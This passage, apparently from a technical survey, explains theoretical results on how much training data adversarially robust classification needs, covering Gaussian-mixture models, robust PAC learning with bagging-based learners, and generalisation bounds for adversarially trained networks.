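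*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) gives further evidence that robustness depends on the data distribution. Altering MNIST and CIFAR-10 images in ways that preserved their meaning changed the robustness of adversarially trained networks.

### The signal that survives an attack

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, treat Gaussian clusters more generally. They allow any mean μ, any covariance matrix Σ shared by the two classes, and perturbations limited in any norm. Their main quantity is the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio

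r = 2·√( (μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z) ),

where z is the permitted perturbation that makes this expression smallest. In other words, r is the distance between the class means, in units of the noise, after the adversary has pushed them as close together as possible. The lowest achievable robust error is Φ(−r/2), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Without an adversary, z is zero and r is the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio.

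Dan and colleagues compare two problems that are equally easy without an adversary. In both, the noise has variance 1 in every coordinate, and the adversary may change each coordinate by up to 6/√d. In the first problem, every coordinate of the mean is 6/√d. In the second, the mean is 6 in the first coordinate and zero in the rest. Both have an ordinary ratio of 12 and a lowest clean error of about one in a billion. In the first problem the adversary can cancel the mean in every coordinate, so r = 0 and no classifier beats chance. In the second it can only reduce the 6 by 6/√d, which hardly matters when d is large.

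The ratio also determines how fast a learner approaches the best robust error. Dan and colleagues prove that for the best learner the excess robust error, meaning the amount above the minimum, is of order

e^(−r²/8) · d/n,

apart from smaller factors in r. Ordinary classification has the same rate with the ordinary ratio in place of r, so in this analysis robustness takes more data only because the adversary lowers the ratio. Suppose μ has a length of 3, the noise has variance 1, and the adversary may move inputs by a Euclidean distance of 1. The ratio then falls from 6 to 4, and the same excess error takes about e^2.5, or 12, times as many examples. In other cases the factor ranges from a constant to an exponential function of d.

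This is consistent with the √d of Schmidt and colleagues. Dan and colleagues compare small excess errors when n is large relative to d, whereas Schmidt and colleagues ask when a learner first reaches 1% error, which happens while n is still far below d. In the example with 100 million coordinates, the attack lowers the ratio by only a quarter, so plenty of signal remains, but a learner with only a handful of examples can't locate it.

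The analysis by Dan and colleagues also shows that, as the number of examples grows, the averaged weights approach μ, which gives the best classifier for clean inputs but not always for perturbed ones. In one of their simulations there are 50 coordinates with noise of variance 1, ε is 0.1, and the mean is 1.1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the others. The best robust classifier uses only the first coordinate and has a robust error of 15.9%. Averaging never gets below 19.9%, because the weights μ also rely on the 49 coordinates whose signal the adversary can erase. Their proposed method avoids this by estimating μ and Σ, computing z from the estimates and subtracting it from the estimated mean.

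*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) extends these results to a simplified version of the architecture behind language models. The model learns each new task from labelled examples in its prompt, called demonstrations, while its weights stay fixed. In the regime the paper analyses, one demonstration is enough to come close to the best clean error, but coming equally close to the best robust error takes on the order of √d demonstrations.

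The noise here stays constant as d grows, so robust learning needs more examples for a slightly different reason than in Schmidt and colleagues' model. The mean has a length of order √d, and the adversary can cancel all but a constant part of it. Averaging N demonstrations gives a slightly wrong direction, which reduces the margin by about √d/(2N). This reduction is harmless without an attack, but when only a constant margin is left, N has to be of order √d. For example, if d = 10,000, the mean has a length of 100. If the adversary can remove 98 of it, the best possible robust error is 2.3%, while averaging 50 demonstrations gives a robust error of about 16%.

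Kumano's lower bound applies only to linear transformers of a fixed depth. It also counts only the demonstrations, not the data used earlier for adversarial training.

### How far these models speak for images

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to algorithms that have to work for most values of θ. As they point out, an algorithm with prior information about θ could need fewer examples, and convolutional networks have some built-in assumptions about images. The noise in real images may also be smaller relative to the signal than in the model. We can't calculate how many photographs robustness requires by putting d = 3,072 into the formula, because nobody knows which σ or constant would apply.

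Photographs also don't form round clusters, because their pixels are strongly correlated. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) studies Gaussian mixtures whose inputs lie on a surface of low dimension k within a space of dimension d. Under its conditions, as d/k grows, the best classifier for clean inputs also becomes optimal for robustness. This removes the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness that limited the averaging method in Dan and colleagues' simulation. But the result assumes that the distribution is known, so it doesn't establish how much data a learner needs.

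Another possibility is that robust classification of photographs is impossible at the usual radii because the classes overlap. Bhagoji and colleagues tested this by looking for pairs of images from different classes whose perturbation sets overlap. The adversary can turn both images in such a pair into the same picture, so any classifier gets at least one of them wrong. The largest number of such pairs, with no image in more than one pair, gives the lowest possible robust error on a data set. If that number is 400 for a data set with 2,000 images in each of two classes, any classifier gets at least 400 of the 4,000 images wrong, or 10%.

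They applied this method to two classes each from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images per class. The classes were very well separated when perturbations were limited in each colour value. When the Euclidean length was limited instead, adversarially trained networks had a higher robust error than the minimum, and the gap grew with the radius. On CIFAR-10, training stopped working beyond a radius of 1.5, although making the two classes indistinguishable took a much larger radius than on the other data sets. So overlap between these images doesn't limit the networks. But the minimum applies only to the sampled images, and a classifier could reach it by memorising them. More images would fill in the space between the classes and could raise the minimum.

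Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, consider the Gaussian assumptions too restrictive and drop them. They assume only that the probability of a label changes smoothly with the input, that the inputs fill a cube fairly evenly, and that few of them are highly ambiguous. Smoothness has an exponent β, and α measures how rare ambiguous inputs are. If β is the same in all directions and αβ < 1, the best guaranteed robust error exceeds the lowest possible clean error by an amount of order

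n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)),

where ε is now a Euclidean distance. The first term is the usual cost of learning from n examples, and the adversary doesn't affect its exponent. The second is the cost of the attack, which no amount of data removes in the worst case. In contrast to the Gaussian model, the adversary doesn't multiply the number of examples needed here. Instead, it sets a floor below which more examples stop helping.

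This bound is far too pessimistic for photographs. With β = 1, α = 1/2 and d = 3,072, halving the first term would require 2²⁰⁴⁹ times as many examples, even for ordinary classification. Networks learn to classify clean photographs from 50,000 examples, so photographs must have much more structure than smoothness alone. The number of examples needed for robust learning then depends on how much of that structure an adversary can erase and how much of what remains a learner can find.

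## Does robustness cost extra data in the worst case?

Schmidt and colleagues proved that an adversary can greatly increase the number of examples a learner needs when the data form two Gaussian clusters. Learning theorists more often look for guarantees that hold for every distribution. Two independent proofs in 2026 showed that, by this standard, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning. But the learner has to be improper, because a proper learner can fail no matter how many examples it has.

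### Robust PAC learning

PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is the standard framework for such guarantees. In the robust version, the learner is given a class of classifiers and the perturbation set of every input, but not the data distribution. A perturbation set can be a ball around the input, contain all rotations of an image, or have no geometric structure.

In the realisable setting, some classifier in the class has zero robust error, and the learner must output a classifier with robust error at most α. In the agnostic setting, the class may contain no classifier with zero robust error, and the learner's output only has to come within α of the lowest robust error in the class. For example, if the lowest robust error is 40% and α = 1%, the learner succeeds by outputting a classifier with a robust error of 41%. In both settings, the learner must succeed with probability at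 least 1 − δ, and the same number of examples must be enough for every distribution that the setting allows.

Let d now be the VC dimension of the class, not the dimension of the inputs. Without an adversary, the number of examples a learner needs is of order

- (d + log(1/δ))/α in the realisable setting,
- (d + log(1/δ))/α² in the agnostic setting.

Ordinary ERM comes close to these rates. It is a proper learner, so ordinary learning gains little from going outside the class.

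### When robust ERM is enough

Robust ERM works if the robust error on the training set is close to the true robust error for every classifier in the class at once, a property known as uniform convergence. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) showed in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* that this property holds whenever what they call the adversarial VC dimension is finite. Each classifier has a pattern of robust successes and failures on a set of labelled inputs. The adversarial VC dimension is the size of the largest set on which the class produces every possible pattern.

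Linear classifiers on inputs with k coordinates have an ordinary VC dimension of k + 1. Cullina and colleagues prove that the adversarial VC dimension is also k + 1 when the perturbation sets are balls in any of the usual norms. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, if the weights are scaled so that ‖w‖₁ = 1, the classifier is robustly correct on an example exactly when its margin exceeds ε. The margins on n examples depend linearly on the k weights and the threshold, so all possible lists of margins lie in a subspace of at most k + 1 dimensions.

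If n is larger than k + 1, some nonzero vector c is perpendicular to this subspace, and we can choose its sign so that its entries add up to at least zero. If we subtract ε from every margin, multiply each result by the matching entry of c, and add up the products, we get −ε times the sum of the entries of c, which is at most zero. But a classifier that was robustly correct exactly where c is positive would make this total greater than zero, so the class can't produce that pattern. Robust ERM therefore learns linear classifiers from order (k + log(1/δ))/α² examples, as *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (2020) points out. This is the ordinary agnostic rate.

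For other classes, the adversarial VC dimension can exceed the ordinary one. In the conference version, *PAC-learning in the presence of adversaries*, Cullina and colleagues describe a class of classifiers on the integer grid. Each classifier labels one grid point +1 and all others −1, so the VC dimension is 1. The adversary may change each coordinate by at most 1. Let the i-th of k negative examples have −1 in coordinate i and 1 everywhere else. A classifier whose positive point y has only 0s and 1s as coordinates fails on the i-th example exactly when yᵢ = 0. The 2ᵏ choices of y give every pattern of failures, so the adversarial VC dimension is at least k.

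This doesn't show that the class takes more data to learn. Every classifier in it fails on all positive examples under attack, so one whose positive point lies far from the data is as good as any. When the adversarial VC dimension is large, a guarantee for robust ERM no longer applies, but robust ERM may still succeed. Cullina and colleagues left open whether an adversary could raise the number of examples needed in the worst case at all.

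### A class on which every proper learner fails

In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. A version with 300 positive inputs, whose perturbation sets don't overlap, shows the idea. For every choice of 100 of these inputs, the class contains one classifier that outputs −1 at a single point in each chosen input's perturbation set and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers output −1 at the same point, and none outputs −1 at an original input.

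Every classifier in the class therefore has zero clean error but fails under attack on 100 of the 300 inputs. The VC dimension is 1 because labelling two points in every possible way would take two classifiers that both output −1 at the first point, and the class contains no such pair.

Suppose the data are uniform over 200 of the 300 inputs. One classifier in the class is robust on all of them, the one that fails on the other 100. To find it, the learner must identify the inputs that never occur. But 100 training examples include at most 100 different inputs, and the learner can't distinguish between the other 200, half of which belong to the distribution. Whichever classifier it chooses fails on 100 inputs. Even if none of these are in the training data, about 50 will belong to the distribution, so the average robust error is 50/200, or 25%. Robust ERM has zero robust training error but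 does no better than any other proper learner.

More examples would solve this version of the problem, since the learner would eventually see all 200 inputs. Montasser and colleagues therefore combine infinitely many such groups of inputs, one for each training set size. They make each classifier wrong on the inputs in every other group. The VC dimension is still 1, but now no number of examples is enough for every distribution.

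The perturbation sets in this construction can be ordinary balls, so only the class is artificial. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any realistic class of neural networks has the same problem. According to Hanneke and Shaeiri, proper learning can still fail for a class of VC dimension 1 even when the learner only has to match classifiers that are robust at a somewhat larger radius than the adversary's.

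An improper learner can classify the 300 inputs with the function that always outputs +1, which is perfectly robust but isn't in the class. A majority vote of any three different classifiers from the class gives this function, because at most one of them outputs −1 at any given point.

### The first learner for every class

Montasser and colleagues also proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation sets. The learner uses boosting, which trains classifiers one after another and gives more weight each time to the cases that earlier classifiers got wrong. Here the cases are the perturbed versions of all training examples, and each classifier comes from running robust ERM on a small subset of order d training examples. Boosting continues until the classifiers' majority vote is correct on every perturbation of every training example.

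The number of classifiers in the final vote depends on the dual VC dimension d\*, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers on which the inputs can produce every pattern of outputs. A vote among order d\* classifiers is enough, so the result depends on only s training examples, where s is of order d·d\*. A function that depends on few examples but is robustly correct on all n of them can't have overfitted by much. With probability at least 1 − δ, its robust error is at most

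(s·ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − s).

The learner thus needs on the order of d·d\*/α examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The dual VC dimension d\* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10. In that case d·d\* is about 20,000, compared with 10 for ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues didn't know whether robust learning can require this exponential growth in examples or whether their method used more than necessary. The method was also far too slow to use, since it makes on the order of n^d calls to robust ERM.

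### Voting among robust ERMs

The exponential growth turned out to be avoidable. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, replaced boosting with bagging, a method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. The learner repeats three steps:

1. It picks a number t at random between n/4 and n − 1.
2. It draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples.
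3. It runs robust ERM on them.

The output is the majority vote of the resulting classifiers. In the realisable setting, this takes only order (d + log(1/δ))/α examples.

A majority vote can withstand an adversary that defeats each voter individually, because the adversary must find a single perturbation that at least half of the voters get wrong, whereas it could use a different perturbation against each voter alone.

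Montasser proves that such shared failures are rare. The proof starts with the classifiers that robust ERM produces from many random training sets of size n. For each input, Montasser picks the perturbation that the largest share of these classifiers misclassify. This choice doesn't depend on any particular training set, so the chosen perturbations can be treated as inputs in an ordinary learning problem. Robust ERM is correct on the whole perturbation set of each training example, including the chosen perturbation. Standard theory then implies that its average error on the chosen perturbations of new inputs is at most of order d/n, apart from a logarithmic factor that Montasser removes with a sharper argument. If a share s of inputs had a perturbation that at least half of the classifiers misclassify, this average error would be at least s/2, so s is also at most of order d/n.

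The argument doesn't work for a single classifier, because its worst perturbations can be different for every training set, as in the example with 300 inputs. A real learner has only one training set, so bagging imitates others by resampling it.

### Why the vote makes at most 60d errors

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently found a similar learner, and their proof uses little more than counting. They resample by keeping each training example with probability 1/2, a method they call binomial bagging. The full version of the learner runs robust ERM on every subset of the training set and takes a majority vote.

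Hanneke and Shaeiri consider m examples on which some classifier in the class is perfectly robust. They leave out each example in turn, form the vote from all subsets of the other m − 1, and check whether the vote is robust on the example left out. They prove that the number of failures, q, is at most 60d, however large m is.

For each failure i, fix a perturbation zᵢ of example i that the vote gets wrong. Half of the 2ᵐ subsets of the full set leave out example i, and at least half of the classifiers trained on those subsets are wrong at zᵢ. So at least a quarter of all subsets give a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the q perturbations. This is only possible if at least 1/16 of the subsets give classifiers that are wrong at q/5 or more of them. (If the share were g, the average would be at most gq + (1 − g)q/5,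 which is less than q/4 whenever g is less than 1/16.)

A class of VC dimension d can produce only a limited number of different error patterns on q points. By a standard result, Sauer's lemma, the number is at most (eq/d)^d when q is at least d, where e is about 2.718. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least

2ᵐ / (16·(eq/d)^d)

different subsets.

But no such pattern can come from many subsets. If robust ERM trains on example i, its classifier is right on the whole perturbation set, including zᵢ. A classifier that is wrong at zᵢ must have come from a subset without example i. All subsets behind the pattern therefore leave out the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets do that. Comparing the two counts gives

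2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially, so the inequality fails for large q. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that it fails whenever q ≥ 60d. For d = 1 there are at most q + 1 patterns, and using that number instead gives a limit of 48 failures.

A new example from the same distribution is interchangeable with the training examples, so with n training examples the expected robust error of the vote is at most 60d/(n + 1). For d = 10, about 60,000 examples guarantee an expected robust error of at most 1%. The number actually needed is probably much lower, since the constant in the proof is not optimized.

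The counting doesn't depend on the size or shape of the perturbation sets. The vote matters in the first step because when a vote is wrong at zᵢ, at least half of its voters are wrong at that same point. If a single classifier is wrong at zᵢ, classifiers trained on other subsets may be right there and wrong elsewhere in the perturbation set. The errors then don't accumulate at any one point, so the counting argument fails.

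To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ rather than only on average, Hanneke and Shaeiri form a vote from the first t examples, for each t from about n/4 to n − 1, and take the majority of these votes. If the final majority is wrong at some perturbation, at least half of the votes are wrong there, so the majority's robust error is at most twice the average robust error of the votes.

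The agnostic setting needs a change to the learner, because robust ERM may now make errors on its own training examples. Instead of a majority, Hanneke and Shaeiri use the share of classifiers that vote for the positive class, averaged over training sets of different sizes, and choose the threshold for this share on held-out examples. If R is the lowest robust error in the class, the learner's robust error is at most

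R + C·( √(R·(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n ),

where C is a constant. With R = 0 this is the realisable rate, and for any R it gives the agnostic rate of (d + log(1/δ))/α². Montasser's own agnostic bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. No learner can improve on the two rates in general, since an adversary whose perturbation sets contain only the original input leaves the learner with an ordinary learning problem.

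The vote also helps explain when a proper learner can succeed. The projection number of a class is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any collection of classifiers from the class, some member of the class agrees with their majority wherever fewer than 1/k of them dissent. When k is finite, Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain a proper robust learner that needs on the order of (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/α examples. The projection number is infinite in the construction of Montasser and colleagues, because a vote among many classifiers from one group is almost unanimously +1 around that group's inputs, but no classifier in the class outputs +1 everywhere there.

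### How many classifiers have to vote?

Training a classifier on each of the 2ⁿ subsets is infeasible, but Montasser shows that a random selection of order d\* + log(1/δ) resampled training sets is enough. The dual VC dimension d\* appears because the selected classifiers have to represent the full vote at every possible input simultaneously. This is uniform convergence with the roles of inputs and classifiers exchanged. Binomial bagging needs only slightly more calls to the learner for each training-set size. Both methods can run their calls in parallel, whereas boosting has to make them one after another.

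In ordinary learning, a majority vote among three ERM classifiers achieves the optimal rate, but Montasser proves that a robust learner can need d\* calls to robust ERM. For every d, he constructs classes of VC dimension d and dual VC dimension 2^(d+1) − 1. If a learner makes fewer than d\* calls, then for some such class and distribution its robust error exceeds 20% with probability at least 1/3, no matter how many training examples it has or how it combines the classifiers.

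The case d = 1, where d\* = 3, shows the difficulty. Each perturbed input in the construction fools at most one classifier in the class. Suppose the learner makes two calls and receives classifiers f₁ and f₂. Let u be a positive input that fools only f₁, and v a negative input that fools only f₂. Then f₁ outputs −1 on both inputs and f₂ outputs +1 on both, so the learner can't determine from these outputs which input is positive. The training examples don't help, because they cover only a small part of the input space and the construction shuffles the inputs separately in each part. A majority vote over three different classifiers is always right, since at most one of them is wrong on any input. For larger d, an input can fool up to 2^d − 1 classifiers, so a majority vote over 2^(d+1) − 1 different classifiers is always right, while a vote over one fewer can tie.

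This limit applies to learners that can access the class only through calls to robust ERM. A learner that could inspect the class directly might need less computation. The number of calls is also much smaller for many familiar classes. For linear classifiers d\* equals d, and for networks of simple threshold units d\* is at most polynomial in d.

### Why Gaussian clusters still take more data

Schmidt and colleagues showed that robustness can raise the number of examples needed from one to order √k, where k is the number of input coordinates. This is consistent with a theorem that robustness raises the worst-case number of examples by at most a constant factor. The theorem compares the hardest distribution for robust learning with the hardest distribution for clean learning, and the two can differ. The table gives the number of examples needed for linear classifiers at a fixed target error,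 ignoring logarithms.

| Distribution | Clean learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest for the task | order k | order k |
| Gaussian clusters | 1 | order √k |

Even without an adversary, learning can take order k examples. Linear classifiers can label some sets of k + 1 inputs in every possible way. If the true labels on such a set are random, the learner can only guess the labels of inputs it hasn't seen, so it has to see most of the set. Order k examples are also enough for robust learning, so an adversary increases the worst-case number of examples by at most a constant factor.

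Gaussian clusters take unusually few examples to learn without an adversary. An adversary removes much of this advantage, but √k is still far below k. In the earlier example with 100 million coordinates, 400 examples brought the robust error close to zero, while the worst-case guarantee for linear classifiers with that many coordinates would require at least hundreds of millions of examples.

The worst-case theorem doesn't establish whether robustness requires much more data for a particular distribution, because the robust requirement can be much larger than the clean one even if both stay below the worst-case bound. Bagging can't remove the extra data requirement in the Gaussian model, since the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every learner, including those that vote.

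Montasser and colleagues made the same distinction in 2019, noting that learning for specific distributions is harder to characterise in general. Even without an adversary, such learning doesn't always require uniform convergence, and ERM isn't always the best method for it.

### Computation and fixed perturbation sets

Bagging turns robust learning into a series of robust ERM problems, which may themselves be intractable. For example, earlier work summarised in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) proved that proper robust learning is computationally hard for the class of classifiers that take the sign of a quadratic polynomial, even when the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. Linear classifiers, however, have an efficient robust learner even when some training labels are randomly wrong. If robust ERM is efficient and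 d\* is moderate, Montasser's method gives an efficient learner in the realisable setting.

The optimal rates also hold for all perturbation sets at once, and a particular adversary can make the problem much easier. Suppose the class contains every possible classifier, so that its VC dimension is infinite, and the adversary may replace any input with any other. Only a constant classifier can then have zero robust error, so in the realisable setting one example is enough to learn which constant is right. In 2022, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro found a learner that is close to optimal for each combination of class and perturbation sets, and a measure of how many examples it needs. Montasser has now proved that this measure is at most a constant times d. A simpler quantity, similar to the VC dimension, has been conjectured to give the exact requirement for each combination, but this is still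 open.

### Would bagging help adversarial training?

For digital images, robust ERM can't fail as completely as in the construction by Montasser and colleagues, because perturbation sets are finite. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour proved that if each set has at most K members, robust ERM learns from on the order of d·log(K)/α examples, up to smaller factors. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, a perturbation can set each of an image's 3,072 colour values to at most 17 levels, so K is at most 17³⁰⁷² and its natural logarithm is at most about 8,700. The guarantee for robust ERM may therefore require thousands of times as many examples as the guarantee for bagging. A factor of log K is unavoidable for proper learners of some classes, but nobody has shown that neural networks are among those classes.

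Neither guarantee is directly useful for large networks. If a network can fit every possible way of splitting the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into two classes, its VC dimension is at least 50,000. The bound of 60d/(n + 1) is then at least about 60, while an error rate can't exceed 1. Bagging might still work better in practice than this bound suggests, and Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether it could improve robust generalisation or reduce robust overfitting.

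Adversarial training nearly meets one condition of their proof, since it can make a network robust to PGD on all of its training images. However, each network in binomial bagging would train on only half of the images, and robust accuracy is sensitive to the amount of data. Voting helps only if the networks fail at different perturbations of the same image. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that perturbations made for one network often fool another network trained on different images. The more often this happens between adversarially trained networks, the less voting can help.

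A fair test would have to attack the majority vote, because an attack on just one of the networks could fail to find perturbations that fool the majority. The vote has no useful gradient for PGD, so one could attack the networks' average loss instead. The baseline could be a single network trained on all the images and stopped at its best checkpoint.

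## What do generalisation bounds say about adversarially trained neural networks?

Guarantees based on VC dimension are too weak for large networks because they must hold for every function the network could represent. Other bounds use the size of the learned weights or the behaviour of the training algorithm. To help explain the results of adversarial training, these bounds should be much larger for the robust gap than for the clean one, and should grow when robust overfitting begins.

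### Linear classifiers

The robust generalisation gap is bounded in terms of the Rademacher complexity of the worst-case losses. For linear classifiers, we can work out exactly what the adversary adds to it. An ℓ∞ adversary lowers the margin y⟨w, x⟩ by ε‖w‖₁, so the complexity of the worst-case margins is

(1/n) · E[ max over w of ( Σ σᵢyᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ · Σ σᵢ ) ].

The first sum gives the ordinary complexity. The second depends only on the total of the coin tosses σᵢ. When this total is negative, weights with a large ‖w‖₁ can raise the complexity. The total is typically about √n in size and is negative half the time, so on average the increase is at most about 0.4·ε/√n times the largest ‖w‖₁ in the class.

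That largest value depends on how the class limits its weights. Suppose the limit is ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, where ‖w‖ₚ = (|w₁|^p + … + |w_d|^p)^(1/p). Then ‖w‖₁ is largest when all the weights are equal, and it reaches W·d^(1−1/p). Yin and colleagues prove that the adversarial complexity R̃ and the ordinary complexity R satisfy

max{ R, c·εW·d^(1−1/p)/√n } ≤ R̃ ≤ R + εW·d^(1−1/p)/√n,

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. An adversary therefore never makes the class simpler. With a limit on the Euclidean length of the weights (p = 2), the extra term grows like √d. With a limit on ‖w‖₁ (p = 1), it doesn't grow with dimension at all.

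A classifier that weights all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image equally, with a weight vector of Euclidean length 1, has ‖w‖₁ = √3,072 ≈ 55. The class includes this classifier only if W is at least that large, which brings back the factor of √d. The limit on ‖w‖₁ therefore helps when a few inputs are enough to predict the label.

*Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extends the analysis to perturbations limited in any ℓr norm. The adversary then lowers the margin by ε times a different norm of w, and the same calculation gives a factor of d^(1−1/p−1/r) whenever the exponent is positive. The exponent depends on r, so the best way to penalise the weights depends on the attack. If the perturbations and the weights both have limited Euclidean length, the exponent is zero and the factor does not grow with dimension.

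Yin and colleagues tested these predictions on MNIST. They adversarially trained linear classifiers on random sets of 1,000 digits and found that a stronger ℓ1 penalty reduced the gap between robust training and test accuracy. The same happened for a four-layer network trained on all of MNIST. However, a penalty can also shrink the gap by lowering training accuracy, so a smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement.

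They also varied the dimension by replacing each pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2, which enlarges the image but keeps its Euclidean length the same. The gap grew with the dimension, as predicted. But halving the pixel values also doubles ε relative to each pixel. In an ordinary photograph with more pixels, the brightness values stay the same, so the length of the image also grows like √d.

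A CIFAR-10 image with colour values around 0.5 has a Euclidean length of about 28, so for p = 2 the ordinary complexity is at most about 28W/√n. The adversary with ε = 8/255 adds at most about 0.7W/√n, an increase of a few per cent that would be the same at any resolution.

### Why deep networks need a different argument

The usual way to bound the Rademacher complexity of deep networks is to count the functions in a cover, which is a finite set of functions such that every function in the class is close to one of them. The fewer functions a cover needs, the smaller the bound.

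In ordinary learning, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) built such a cover layer by layer. Let W now be a layer's weight matrix, with d inputs and m outputs, and let a be the sum of the absolute values of its entries. W is a weighted average of matrices that each have a single nonzero entry, equal to a or −a. If we draw k of these matrices at random with the right probabilities and average them, the result is typically within a/√k of W. For inputs X of total length b, the layer's output then changes by at most about ab/√k. There are 2dm matrices to draw from, so at most (2dm)^k averages are possible. An accuracy of τ needs k of about a²b²/τ², which gives

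log(size of the cover) ≤ about (a²b²/τ²) · ln(2dm).

The width and the input dimension appear only inside a logarithm.

The argument assumes that the inputs X are fixed, but in adversarial training the perturbed image depends on the weights of every layer, including the deeper ones. Replacing a network with its nearest neighbour in the cover also changes the worst perturbation, so the two networks no longer receive the same input.

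Earlier researchers avoided this problem, but their methods had drawbacks. Yin and colleagues bounded a substitute loss that is easier to analyse than the true robust loss. Awasthi and colleagues bounded the robust loss of two-layer networks directly, but their general bound has an extra factor of about √(dm), which is about 1,750 for CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 neurons. Other researchers covered the perturbation set as well as the functions, which adds a factor of at least √d.

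In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) remove these factors in two steps. First, they compare two networks at a single perturbed input. Suppose network 1 has a worst-case loss of 0.9, which it reaches at x′, and network 2 has a worst-case loss of 0.8. Network 2's loss at x′ is at most 0.8, so the two networks' losses there differ by at least 0.1. In general, the difference between two networks' worst-case losses is never more than the difference between their ordinary losses at some point in the perturbation set.

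The second step is to build a cover that works for every perturbed input at once, which the paper calls a uniform cover. The point x′ depends on both networks, so each weight matrix needs a replacement that is good wherever x′ is. (The paper's definition would allow the replacement to vary with the input, which isn't quite enough.) The random averages above have this property because they are close to W itself, not only to its output on particular images. The cover is therefore no larger than in ordinary learning.

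### What the bound implies for CIFAR-10

For a network with k ReLU layers, the result of Xiao and colleagues is that with high probability

robust gap ≤ C · B̃/(γ√n) · s₁s₂⋯s_k · ( (a₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (a_k/s_k)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

plus a small term for an unlucky sample. C stands for constants and logarithms. The other quantities are:

- B̃, the greatest Euclidean length of any perturbed training input, which is at most B + √d·ε if the unperturbed inputs have length at most B;
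- γ, a margin. On the training set, the bound counts an example as an error if some perturbation brings its margin down to γ or less;
- sᵢ, the spectral norm of layer i, which is the most the layer can stretch an input. The product of these norms limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network;
- aᵢ, the sum of the absolute weights in layer i. The ratio aᵢ/sᵢ is 1 if only one weight is nonzero and large if many weights matter.

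Replacing B̃ with B gives the bound for ordinary learning. With d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the difference between them, √d·ε, is about 1.7, compared with an input length of about 28, so the robust bound is only about 6% higher than the ordinary one for the same weights and margin. We can't expect to remove this increase entirely, because Yin and colleagues proved that a term of order ε√d/√n is unavoidable for networks whose spectral norms have a bounded product.

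The measured gaps differ far more. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) gives the following figures for VGG networks, an older convolutional design:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard generalisation gap | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
| Robust generalisation gap | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |

On CIFAR-10, the robust gap is more than five times the standard gap. The bound can explain this only if adversarial training produces weights with larger norms, relative to the margins, than standard training does.

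Norms can't fully explain the gap. In the adversarially trained network of Raghunathan and colleagues, the robust gap was about four times the clean gap, even though both were measured on the same weights and therefore the same norms. In the formula, only γ could account for the difference, since margins are smaller on perturbed images than on clean ones. They would have to be about four times smaller for the bound to grow by the same factor as the gap.

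Xiao and colleagues show that the best known upper bounds on the robust and standard generalisation gaps are nearly identical. They conclude that robust and standard generalisation have nearly identical complexity, but this doesn't follow, because two gaps can be very different and still lie below the same bound, especially when the bound is large.

This bound is very large. In a network with three layers of 1,000 × 1,000 random weights, a/s is about 12,600 for each layer. The network can't reach a margin above about 1.4·B̃·s₁s₂s₃ on any input, so the factor B̃·s₁s₂s₃/γ is at least 0.7 for any margin it attains. With 50,000 examples and C = 1, the bound on the gap between the two error rates is then at least 200, although that gap can't exceed 1. Trained weights aren't random, but a/s would have to fall to about 60 in each layer for the bound to drop below 1, and even the identity matrix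 of this size has a ratio of 1,000.

### Algorithmic stability

Norm-based bounds apply to any network with the given weights, regardless of how it was trained, whereas stability bounds depend on the training algorithm. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant τ if replacing any one training example changes the expected loss on any input by at most τ. The expected generalisation gap is then at most τ, because a training example differs from a new one only in that the algorithm used it, and swapping the two changes only one example in the training set.

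Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights using one randomly chosen example at a time. We can compare two runs that make the same random choices on data sets of n examples that differ in only one. Suppose the loss is convex and smooth in the weights and changes by at most L per unit change in them, and the step size α is small enough. Then a step in which both runs use the same example doesn't move their weights further apart. Each step has probability 1/n of using the differing example, and such a step adds at most 2αL to the distance between the weights. After T steps the expected distance is at most 2αLT/n, so the gap is at most 2L²αT/n, which is small if n is large.

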